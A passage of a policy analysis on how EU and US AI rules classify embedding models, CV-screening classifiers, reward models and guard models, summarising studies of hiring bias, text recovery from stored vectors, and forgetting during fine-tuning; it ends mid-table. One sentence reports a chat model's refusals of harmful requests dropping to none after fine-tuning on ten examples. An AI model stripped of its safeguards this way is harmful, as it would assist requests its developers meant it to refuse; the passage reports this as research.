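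A system that profiles people cannot use any of these exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Predicting who would do a job well is profiling, though grouping people by age or height may not be. A system that ranks candidates on their merits will therefore almost always be high-risk, however small its role in the final decision. This is the clearest reason test model D cannot be exempt.

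Providers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. Suppose the software firm sells one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares those skills with the vacancy and a third that sorts the results. The Commission would assess the three as a single system if their joint output materially influenced the choice of candidates. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. A genuinely separate function, such as scheduling interviews, can remain exempt.

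The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where employers can check the system's status before buying it. National authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to escape the rules.

Some rules apply even to systems that are not high-risk. One is the ban on inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this ban as limited to biometric data, which in its draft includes the way someone types but not the meaning of the text. A classifier that judged an applicant's enthusiasm from a cover letter would probably fall outside the ban, but it would still be high-risk because it evaluates a candidate. Chatbots must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026)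 notes that the 2026 changes to the Act did not delay this requirement, which took effect on 2 August.

### The 2026 changes to dates and safety components

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets two dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
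|---|---|---|
| uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| safety components and products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the provider has lawfully supplied the first unit of that type and model. If the software firm starts selling its recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. The regulation does not say whether retraining the classifier on newer applications would be a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

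The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

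For example, a search tool built into a medical device to help staff find pages of the manual would normally count as user assistance. But if staff relied on it for emergency instructions during an operation, a wrong result could injure a patient, and the provider could hardly call it a convenience. Here too, the classification depends on the consequences of a failure, not on whether the tool uses an embedding model or a chatbot.

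Being a safety component makes an AI system high-risk only if the product itself needs an independent safety assessment under one of the laws in Annex I. The Omnibus adds that an assessment required solely for other reasons, such as radio interference, does not count. It also stops the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

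### What providers and deployers must do

"Provider" means the same for systems as for models, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system. For test model D, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The provider has most of the duties and often needs information from whoever made the underlying model.

| Duty | Who has it | What they may need from the model's maker |
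|---|---|---|
| identify and reduce risks | provider | known limitations and failures |
| use training and test data of suitable quality | provider | where the original training data came from |
| write technical documentation | provider | the model's design and training method |
| ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | provider | test results and known weaknesses |
| make human oversight possible | provider | what the scores mean and how reliable they are |
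| assign competent people to oversee the system | deployer | usually nothing beyond the provider's instructions |
| tell applicants that the system is in use | deployer | nothing |

Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it conforms to the Act, sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the system. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and correct problems that appear later. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

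The data requirement is hard to meet for a company that starts from someone else's weights. The software firm knows which job applications it used to train D, but may know almost nothing about the trillions of tokens used to train the base model. Article 10 requires suitable "training, validation and testing data sets" without saying whether this includes another company's pre-training data. A literal reading would include it, but few companies could then build a high-risk system on an open model. Carefully testing the finished classifier for bias seems a more realistic way to meet the requirement.

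### What the maker of a model must supply

Article 25(4) of the AI Act addresses this lack of information by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a part of it. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of parts, so there is now little doubt that the duty covers models outside the general-purpose class. It also introduced fines for breaches of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

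The duty does not apply to those who make "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models" public under an open-source licence. This exception is better read as covering ordinary AI models, because the drafters would have had no reason to exclude general-purpose models unless a model is a kind of component. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, written before the EU formally adopted the Omnibus, also reads the exception as covering every open-source input except general-purpose models. A regulator could still argue that an open-source embedding model is not exempt, because the exception does not mention ordinary AI models and the main rule now lists them separately from components.

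| Model supplied for a high-risk system | Is a written agreement required? |
|---|---|
| general-purpose, closed | yes |
| general-purpose, open-source | yes |
| not general-purpose, closed | yes |
| not general-purpose, open-source | probably not |

The rules for models don't require Alibaba to give documentation on Qwen3, an open-source general-purpose model, to companies that build it into their systems. Oddly, Article 25 would still require Alibaba to have a written agreement with every provider that uses Qwen3 in a high-risk system, including companies that downloaded the weights without telling Alibaba. If the software firm made D from Qwen3-8B, the two companies could argue that the system contains only D, which is no longer general-purpose. But nearly all of D's weights came from Alibaba, and Article 25 sets no threshold for how much a model must change before its original maker stops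 being a supplier.

Schnurr also points out that a provider that rents a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's developer. An AI agent may call a web service while it is running, and the operator may never learn that the service has become part of a high-risk system. Many such services are free but not open-source, so the exception does not cover them. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if the duty seems too uncertain. Apple and Microsoft, which could both be such suppliers, were among the companies that gave support or input to the series of papers, but the difficulty is apparent from the text of Article 25. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, and the Commission is preparing guidelines on the article.

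A different part of Article 25 applies when someone uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose. An employer that uses a general document classifier to select job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by stating clearly in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

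The maker of an embedding model or classifier outside the general-purpose class still does not have to publish a summary of its training data, prepare documentation for the AI Office or register the model. If the model is closed and becomes part of a high-risk system, the maker must agree to help that system's provider, but only through a private contract. Rejected job applicants can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, but they have no right to see what the model's maker disclosed. If the system is not high-risk, the maker does not need an agreement with its provider.

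### Automated decisions in US law

American rules on automated hiring also depend on how a tool is used, but the human's role in the decision matters more. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

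Test model D produces this sort of output, but the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to override human conclusions. An employer that treats D's label as one minor factor among several may not need an audit, though the same product would still be high-risk in the EU.

California's privacy regulations, approved in September 2025, cover technology that uses personal information to replace or substantially replace human decisions. Businesses that use it for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, in some cases, let people opt out. The rules do not apply if a person who understands the output considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.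 An employer could therefore use D outside these rules by giving a trained recruiter this role.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, was closer to the EU's approach. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as those about employment or lending. It required developers to tell deployers about training data, limitations and testing, and required deployers to assess the system's impact. The legislature later postponed the start from February to June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite the law, so the 2024 text is a better guide to the law's original design than to a company's current duties.

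New York City and California place these duties mainly on the business that uses the tool. An employer may well demand test results from its software supplier, and the supplier may pass the request on to the model's developer. But neither set of rules requires the developer of an embedding model to publish documentation just because an employer uses the model to sort CVs.

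## Embedding models

Test models A (Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B) and B (Microsoft's e5-mistral-7b-instruct) fall outside most of the definitions because they output vectors rather than text. Companies can still use them to rank job applicants or search medical files, and researchers have found bias and privacy problems in embedding models.

### How each definition treats the two models

| Definition | Model A | Model B | Reason |
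|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, Executive Order 14319 | no | no | a vector is not a natural-language response |
| LLM, ISO/IEC draft | plausibly | plausibly | each encodes how language works and helps with several language tasks |
| generative AI, California | probably not | probably not | nobody reads, watches or listens to a vector |
| general-purpose AI model, EU indicative test | not on its own | no | neither generates language, images or video |
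| foundation model, SB 53 | doubtful | doubtful | depends on the meaning of "generality of output" |
| frontier model, SB 53 | no | no | training compute is far below 10²⁶ operations |

The ISO/IEC draft's definition is closest to the way many researchers use the term. For example, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) call large embedding models "a special class of LLMs" in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*.

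A passes the compute half of the EU test, because the European Commission counts the compute used to train the starting weights. B's compute is unknown because Mistral AI has not published the training data for Mistral-7B, the model B came from. A model of that size passes the 10²³ FLOP threshold after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Both A and B fail the output half of the test, so B's compute doesn't change the result.

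GritLM-7B also began as Mistral-7B. Its developers trained it both to produce vectors that can be compared and to predict the next token, so the same weights can be used to find documents and write about them. It therefore meets the output half of the EU test, and probably the executive order's definition, even when a customer uses it only for search.

### One task or many?

The EU test has an exception for unusually versatile models, so A and B could still qualify if their uses count as a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers train models like B for search, classification and clustering, which look like distinct tasks. B also takes a written instruction with each query, so a user can change the task without retraining the model.

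A is competent in at least one specialised field, recruitment. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested 11 embedding models on matching freelancers to project descriptions. They used A as published, without training it on recruitment data. It came joint second with a ranking score of 0.65 out of 1, and the best model scored 0.72.

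On the other hand, A and B perform a single operation, and other software does the rest. A search tool compares the vectors, a clustering program groups them, and a developer usually trains a separate small model to classify them. One of the European Commission's examples supports counting that single operation as one task. The Commission describes transcribing speech as "a narrow set of tasks", even though hospitals, courts and film studios all need transcripts.

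The comparison with transcription isn't perfect, because B's vector for a query changes with the instruction. Still, the narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Commission links generality to generating language. An embedding model can't do that, though it may store much of the same knowledge as a generative model.

California's SB 53 requires a foundation model to be designed for generality of output. That phrase more likely refers to the variety of things a model can produce than to the number of uses its output has, which would exclude A and B. Alibaba and Microsoft did design their models for use in many products, and one could call a vector that serves search, matching and clustering a general output. But SB 53 separately requires that people can adapt the model to a wide range of tasks. If "generality of output" also referred to the number of uses, it would add almost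 nothing to that condition, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law redundant.

This has no practical effect for A, because its training compute is less than 1/700 of California's threshold. It would matter if a company turned its own frontier model into an embedding model. The compute from the original training run would count towards the new model's total, so the new model's status would depend entirely on what "generality of output" means.

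### Duties that stay with the base model

The provider of a language model keeps its duties for that model when someone makes an embedding model from it. Alibaba still needs a copyright policy and a training summary for Qwen3-0.6B, and these duties extend to the data it added to make its embedding model. Mistral AI has the same two duties for Mistral-7B if that is a general-purpose model. Microsoft has neither duty for the embedding model it made from Mistral-7B.

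According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider's documentation for a closed base model should also help other companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations. But a recruitment firm that ranks people using vectors made from a chat model's weights would learn little about those rankings from a description of how well the model writes and reasons.

Even if the Commission decided that A and B were general-purpose models in their own right, the open-source exemptions would probably mean their providers only had to produce the copyright policy and the training summary. Neither document has to cover how a model ranks job applicants, so the dispute over "distinct tasks" matters more for copyright holders than for the people these models affect.

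### The 2024 study of CV searches

Wilson and Caliskan tested B, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, a version of B with further training, as recruitment tools. They took 554 publicly available CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and headed each CV with a name that Americans associate with Black women, Black men, White women or White men. Each model turned the texts into vectors, and the researchers selected the 10% of CVs closest to each job description. They then checked whether any group appeared in the selection significantly more often than another.

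The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%. In direct comparisons, they always favoured White men over Black men. All the results in favour of Black names came from B, so B may be less racially biased than the other two models for some occupations.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of names. For the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, the pattern reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The first set is probably closer to what a real employer would receive, but part of the measured preference seems to be for common names, whichever group they belong to.

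### Later tests and corrections

The 85.1% figure measures how often a preference appears, but not its size. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) makes this criticism and reanalyses the data. For the top 50 candidates in each search, it divides the selection rate of the least-selected group by that of the most-selected group. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory. GritLM's average was just below that level, at 0.763, but individual results ranged from 0.042 to 1. An employer with one vacancy could therefore get a perfectly balanced shortlist or one that almost entirely excludes a group.

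Newer chat models show a different pattern. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen text-generating models on CV screening, and only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White or male candidates. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that alignment training may have shifted the models' preferences. A and B come from base models, which have not had that training, so their preferences may not have shifted the same way.

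Jouanneau and colleagues tested A for gender bias in five languages. They used a language model to make 669 altered copies of freelancer profiles, changing only signs of gender such as pronouns and job titles. In English and Dutch, these changes moved a profile by less than half a place on average. In French, Spanish and German, where many job titles have masculine and feminine forms, the average was 80 to 123 places.

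Most of these shifts were too far down the list for a recruiter to see, but some affected the top ten. In German, when at least one version of a profile reached the top ten, the other did not in 28% of cases. A also tended to rank the masculine version higher in all three languages. An audit in English alone would have missed the problem. E5 base, an older and much smaller model, was far worse. Its average shift in French was 525 places, and it almost always ranked the masculine version higher.

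Deleting names and pronouns from CVs before creating the vectors may not hide applicants' gender from a recruitment system. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, using synthetic CVs and nine embedding models. They trained a classifier to predict gender from the vectors and some structured CV data. It was right at least 96.9% of the time with the original texts and 74.5% to 80.2% of the time after the deletions, compared with about 50% for guessing. A recruitment system could therefore learn to use gender without anyone noticing, though this doesn't prove that a ranking based on the vectors would be unfair.

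Changing candidates' names can alter their ranking even when they all have the same name. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) examined search models that keep a separate vector for each token. The experiment gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then replaced it with another shared name. The top candidate changed in 17% of trials with ten candidates and 45.5% with fifty. Because the candidates always shared a name, the test cannot show an advantage for one group, but the change would give a recruiter no good reason to prefer a different person.

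Poor statistics can also make bias look more certain than it is. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) describes an error in an early version of its analysis, which compared every man's biography with every woman's in the same profession. This produced up to 290 million pairs from far fewer people. The significance test treated the pairs as independent, so a trivial difference of 0.0046 between two models looked like overwhelming evidence.

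Yadav then compared results across 28 professions instead. Fine-tuning by distillation increased the measured gender bias, while fine-tuning on a yes-or-no classification task made no clear difference. The distillation result is fragile. It sometimes reversed when Yadav adjusted for the overall arrangement of the vectors, though a second test on stereotypes partly supported it. If the result holds, the choice of training method can affect job applicants even when a modifier uses far too little compute to become the provider of a new model.

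### Recovering text from stored vectors

Search systems usually keep their vectors in a database. Researchers have shown that text can be at least partly recovered from its vector, but some companies store only the vectors because they assume nobody can do this. According to *ALGEN* (2025), Song and Raghunathan recovered over half the words in a text from its vector in 2020, though not their order. In 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in their best setting.

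Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried the 2023 method on newer commercial models. They assumed an attacker had obtained the vectors and could use the embedding model. Each test used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts recovered exactly | General prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
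| Mistral AI's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

Many of the other attempts came close to the original wording. But the health-related texts were short prompts about medical topics, often with predictable phrasing, and real medical records could be harder to recover. Elaasar and Lopes also didn't measure how often the method recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) addresses that question more directly, reporting a leakage rate above 80% for sensitive information in emails from the energy company Enron, for every embedding model tested.

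All the reconstruction methods that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. A company that keeps its embedding model private therefore has some protection. A and B lack this protection because anyone can download them. Neither was among the three models in the table, so their recovery rates could be higher or lower.

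The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any person whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. A vector stored next to an applicant's name is personal data even if nobody can recover the text. The recovery results matter more for vectors stored without names, because a company would struggle to defend calling them anonymous if the original text identified someone and an attacker could realistically reconstruct it.

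The GDPR also requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. As Elaasar and Lopes point out, a company that deletes its documents but keeps the vectors may still hold recoverable text. By the same reasoning, a company that has to erase someone's data should normally delete the vectors too.

### Who has to look for these problems

| Problem | Duty that could reveal it | Who has the duty | Does it apply now? |
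|---|---|---|---|
| a CV search favours one group | examine data and test for bias under the EU's high-risk rules | the firm that sells the recruitment system | no, from 2 December 2027 |
| a CV search favours one group | annual independent audit in New York City | the employer | yes, if it relies on the tool heavily enough |
| vectors reveal gender after names are gone | examine data and test for bias under the EU's high-risk rules | the firm that sells the recruitment system | no, from 2 December 2027 |
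| an attacker can recover text from vectors | security and data minimisation under the GDPR | the organisation that decides to store the vectors | yes |

Merely publishing A and B does not give Alibaba and Microsoft any of these duties. US law forbids employers to choose staff by race or sex, so an employer that uses a biased search tool could be liable. But a rejected applicant rarely sees how the tool ranked everyone else, and the ban does not by itself require anyone to test an embedding model in advance. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan note that few laws require audits of AI hiring systems.

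The EU has made voluntary testing easier. Checking for racial bias can require data about people's race, which the GDPR tightly restricts. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment extends this permission in connection with AI models and systems, but only where using the data is strictly necessary. Alibaba may therefore be able to use such data to test A, but it doesn't have to.

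The GDPR duty is hard to meet in practice because an organisation can't properly judge the risk of storing vectors without knowing how much text an attacker could recover from them. The rules on AI models don't require the developer of an embedding model to measure this, so a company that uses A may have to run the tests itself or treat the vectors as carefully as the original documents.

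## Classifiers and reward models

An embedding model could arguably be called general, because its vectors have many uses. A classifier can also be hard to place outside the definitions, even though it only returns one of a few fixed labels. Test model D, the CV-screening classifier, is an example because a software firm can get the same decisions from one chat model in three ways, and most of the definitions don't treat all three alike.

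### Three versions of the CV classifier

Suppose the firm starts from Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's open chat model. In the prompted version, it leaves the weights unchanged and sends the model each application with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no". In the fine-tuned version, it trains the model on past applications until the model writes only those two words. In the two-label version, which is test model D in its usual form, the firm replaces the output head with one that returns scores for "invite" and "do not invite".

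The prompted and two-label versions can be almost the same thing. The output head of Qwen3-8B has a row of 4,096 weights for each of its 151,669 tokens. Multiplying a row by the final vector gives that token's score, z. If the firm's software compares only "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The other 151,667 scores do not affect the result. The firm could delete their rows to get a two-label classifier without any training. That classifier would give every applicant exactly the same score as the prompted chat model.

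| Definition | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Two-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, Executive Order 14319 | yes | probably | no |
| LLM, ISO/IEC draft | yes | doubtful | probably not |
| generative AI, California | yes | arguable | probably not |
| EU indicative test for general-purpose models | passes | passes | fails |
| general-purpose AI model, Article 3(63) | yes | depends on its remaining abilities | almost certainly not |
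| foundation model, SB 53 | yes | doubtful | no |
| frontier model, SB 53 | no | no | no |
| high-risk AI system, EU (the finished product) | yes | yes | yes |

Most of the doubt concerns the fine-tuned version. A one-word answer is still a natural-language response, so the executive order's definition probably covers the model. The ISO/IEC draft requires a variety of tasks and SB 53 requires a design for general output, and the firm's fine-tuning has moved the model away from both. California's definition depends on what a system can generate. A single "yes" hardly counts as content, but the model still has its full output head and might write more with a different prompt.

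For the software firm, these differences change little. If it only prompts Qwen3-8B, it does not modify the model, so Alibaba remains the provider. Fine-tuning the model on 100,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each would use 100 million tokens, far below the 12 trillion that would make the firm the provider of a new model. All three versions also result in the same high-risk recruitment system. If the firm used the same weights to sort customer emails, the product would most likely be a minimal-risk system, for which the Act prescribes no obligations, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

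If a US federal agency buys the classifier, the contract terms for LLMs would normally apply to the prompted version but not to the two-label one, even if the two gave identical scores.

They also matter for a company that pre-trains a model and never releases it. For example, a large employer might use its own general-purpose model to screen applicants in the EU. The European Commission treats internal use that affects people's rights as placing a model on the market, so the employer would take on all the duties of a provider if it used the prompted version. If it used the two-label version, it could argue that the only model it uses is not general-purpose.

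The European Commission might answer with its lifecycle rule, which treats every version a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Read literally, the rule would make a classifier with two outputs a general-purpose AI model. That reading seems to stretch a rule meant to give providers legal certainty about their updates, and guidelines can't override the definition in the Act. Outsiders could also find the rule hard to apply, because the Commission admits that identifying a new model may require non-public details of its training.

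### The comparison with speech transcription

The closest official example is the Commission's speech-transcription model, which passes the indicative test but falls outside the definition because it does only one job. Like the fine-tuned version, it writes text for a narrow purpose, and its training compute is similar (10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3-8B). The two-label version is closer to the Commission's chess model, which produces none of the listed outputs.

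Comparing the fine-tuned classifier to the transcription model is weak because their training histories differ. The transcription model never had other abilities to lose. The classifier was trained almost entirely on general text, and only a small final part of its training concerned job applications. Whether it can now do only one job competently is a factual question about which abilities the fine-tuning removed.

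### What a classifier keeps from its base model

Judged by its behaviour alone, a model narrows very quickly during fine-tuning. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, a model with 13 billion parameters, to write "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 training steps, it answered 90% of unrelated trivia questions with one of those two words. After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of translation requests.

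Much of this early change concerned only the format of the answers. When the team shuffled the labels, so that the model could learn nothing except to write "True" or "False", the first training step moved the weights in almost the same direction as with the correct labels. The team also tried training a small, removable set of input vectors to absorb the format, and then training the model itself. After removing those vectors, the team found that the model could still summarise a report on a Grand Prix, whereas the ordinary fine-tuned model wrote "True". But this method prevents the loss rather than reversing it, so it doesn't prove that the ordinary fine-tuned model still had its skills.

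*Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar behaviour in Meta's Llama-2 after training on only 2,000 examples. Models trained on classification scored almost zero on writing tasks because they mostly produced labels. The prompts may have contributed, since prompts for different tasks began with the same symbols, which could have led a model to treat a new task as the one it had learned.

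Other experiments test whether the knowledge is still there. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

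The team next retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was close to 100% if the retraining began within those 150 steps, and still 96% if it began after all the training on new people. The retraining included no information about the people in the test, so the model must have kept those facts in its weights. Safety training showed the same pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially resisted 100% of harmful requests, then none after training on ten examples, and about 99% after further training on ten examples of refusals.

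But some of the loss is permanent. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) separates two effects of fine-tuning on new facts. One moves the model's representations of all the old facts in a common direction, which hides the facts but leaves their relationships mostly intact. The other slowly alters individual facts and permanently erases some of them. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts back.

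The hiding effect appears when the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, and "yes" and "no" are about as concentrated as answers can be. This suggests that fine-tuning a CV classifier hides much of what the base model knew, and that longer training erases more of it. The inference is tentative because Palit and colleagues studied factual recall rather than classification. They also found that continuing the same training restored a pretrained model's old facts only when the new questions gave no clue to their answers. Job applications are full of clues, so continued training alone is unlikely to restore the classifier's old knowledge.

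None of these experiments replaced the output head, so the mechanism of forgetting is the best guide to the two-label version. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) describes recoverable forgetting as a broken link between intact internal representations and the output layer. Replacing the head deliberately breaks that link. If the firm trains only the new head, the layers below don't change, and anyone with the file could restore Qwen3-8B by attaching Alibaba's original head, which has about 620 million weights.

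The outcome is less certain if the firm also trains the layers. With two labels, the training signal that reaches the final vector h is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = (p - y)(w_{\text{invite}} - w_{\text{not}})$$

Here p is the predicted probability of "invite", y is 1 if the correct label is "invite" and 0 if it isn't, and the two w's are the rows of the new head. At each step, every application pushes the final vector one way or the other along the same line in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The training therefore puts little direct pressure on information that lies in other directions, such as French grammar. But nothing protects that information, and the changes in the lower layers are less orderly. If the original head were put back on such a model, it would probably work poorly at first and improve with a little training. A researcher could test this prediction with little compute.

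### Should general weights be regulated as general?

These results support an argument for considering more than a classifier's output. Article 3(63) refers to what a model is capable of, and if brief training can restore an ability, it seems artificial to say that the model lost it. A rule based only on outputs would also be easy to avoid, since a company could delete all but two rows of the output head and leave every other layer unchanged.

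The argument is weaker than it seems for test model D, because Alibaba already has the provider's duties for Qwen3-8B, and anyone who wants the general model can download it instead of reconstructing it from a CV classifier. A second set of duties would mostly repeat the first. It would also not help job applicants, because the duties concern copyright and documentation rather than fair selection.

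The legal phrase "capable of competently performing" also more naturally describes what a model can already do than what it could do after retraining. If retraining counted, almost any large neural network would qualify, because a developer with enough data could adapt it to other tasks.

The argument is much stronger when the base model is secret. If a company published a classifier made from an unreleased frontier model, it would be publishing nearly all of that model's weights. An outsider could train a new output head on ordinary text and might recover much of the original's ability. Under the EU's lifecycle rule, the company's duty to protect the weights of a systemic-risk model would extend to the classifier, which is a sensible result. The definition should depend on how much work it takes to restore the general abilities and whether people outside the company could do it, not on how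 many labels the model has.

### Reward models

Companies rarely release the reward models they use in training, although researchers have published some. No definition clearly covers a reward model whose head has been replaced. It returns a score, which is neither a natural-language response nor content, and it fails the output half of the EU test. There is a stronger case for calling reward models general than there is for test model D, because they may have to judge poems, legal advice and computer code, but they perform the same operation on all of them.

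A company can have an ordinary chat model grade answers instead of building a separate reward model. Even if the company uses the chat model only for grading, the Commission could consider it to be on the market, because the grading may be an internal process essential to the product. That conclusion is much harder to reach if the company replaces the chat model's head so that it returns a score.

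A reward can even come from two unmodified language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use the formula

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to answer y after prompt x, β is a constant, and c(x) depends only on the prompt. An answer gets a high reward if the second model assigns it a much higher probability than the first does. Both models could be large language models under every definition discussed here, even though together they work as a reward model.

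Reward models carry over preferences from their base models in addition to measuring human preferences, which may be a reason for legislators not to ignore them. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "love".

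Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. On average, the ten best answers included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama. When the questions asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as one would expect if the scores reflected values. The Llama and Gemma chat models showed the same difference in their word probabilities, as did the base models before any chat training.

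To rule out differences in the preference data, the team trained its own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off. In tests with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. Even with that much data, reward models built from Qwen still differed from both of the others.

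The gap was also striking in another research group's reward models, which were trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The developers had kept the language model's output head and added a training term that preserves the ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may have helped the base model's preferences persist, but they did not isolate the cause.

This is the most direct evidence that traits of a base model can persist after its output head is removed. But most of the tests used one-word answers, and the controlled training used models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters. The study also didn't train a chatbot on each reward model, so it infers the effect on chatbots from the reward scores. A preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't harmful in itself, but the result shows that a developer's choice of base model can affect which answers a reward model scores highly.

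The same could be true of test model D, which would probably learn from fewer than 100,000 past applications. Christian and colleagues cite a 2009 study of agentic and communal language in recommendation letters for men and women. If D inherited a preference for one kind of language, it might favour one sex without seeing an applicant's name, though no experiment described here tests this.

### Does the duty to document training cover the reward model?

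The EU's documentation duty probably covers the existence and role of a reward model, but not its full history. According to the European Commission, the technical documentation for a general-purpose AI model must describe its training process and data. Annex XI of the Act also requires the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. A provider that used a reward model could hardly explain what its model optimises for without mentioning it. But nothing clearly requires the provider to name the reward model's own base model, describe its training data or test it for inherited preferences. The Commission also excludes the reward model's training from the compute count, which suggests that it sees the reward model as a tool rather than as part of the finished model.

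The public summary of training content may reveal even less. If a provider trains a chat model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, those pairs are part of the chat model's training data. If it instead uses the pairs to train a reward model, the chat model learns only from the reward model's scores, and the provider could argue that the pairs don't belong in the summary. The pairs would then shape the chat model without appearing in any public document.

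Providers can reply that regulators should judge the finished model, since any harmful effect of the reward model ought to appear there. That argument works for obvious failures, such as a chatbot that helps build weapons, but less well for a slight bias in the model's values, which evaluators would have to know to look for. Knowing which base model the reward model was built from would help them decide what to test. Under the current rules, the AI Office could request technical documentation that might name that base model, but providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare this documentation.

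## Guard models

Guard models check prompts and answers while people are using a chatbot, whereas reward models influence the chatbot during training. The law mostly treats guard models as safety features of the chatbot. This works fairly well when one company makes both, but less well when a developer publishes a guard model that anyone can put in front of any chatbot. In that case, the rules on AI models don't require anyone to measure how often the guard model blocks harmless messages or which languages it handles badly.

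### The main guard models

| Guard | Built from | Parameters | Output | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
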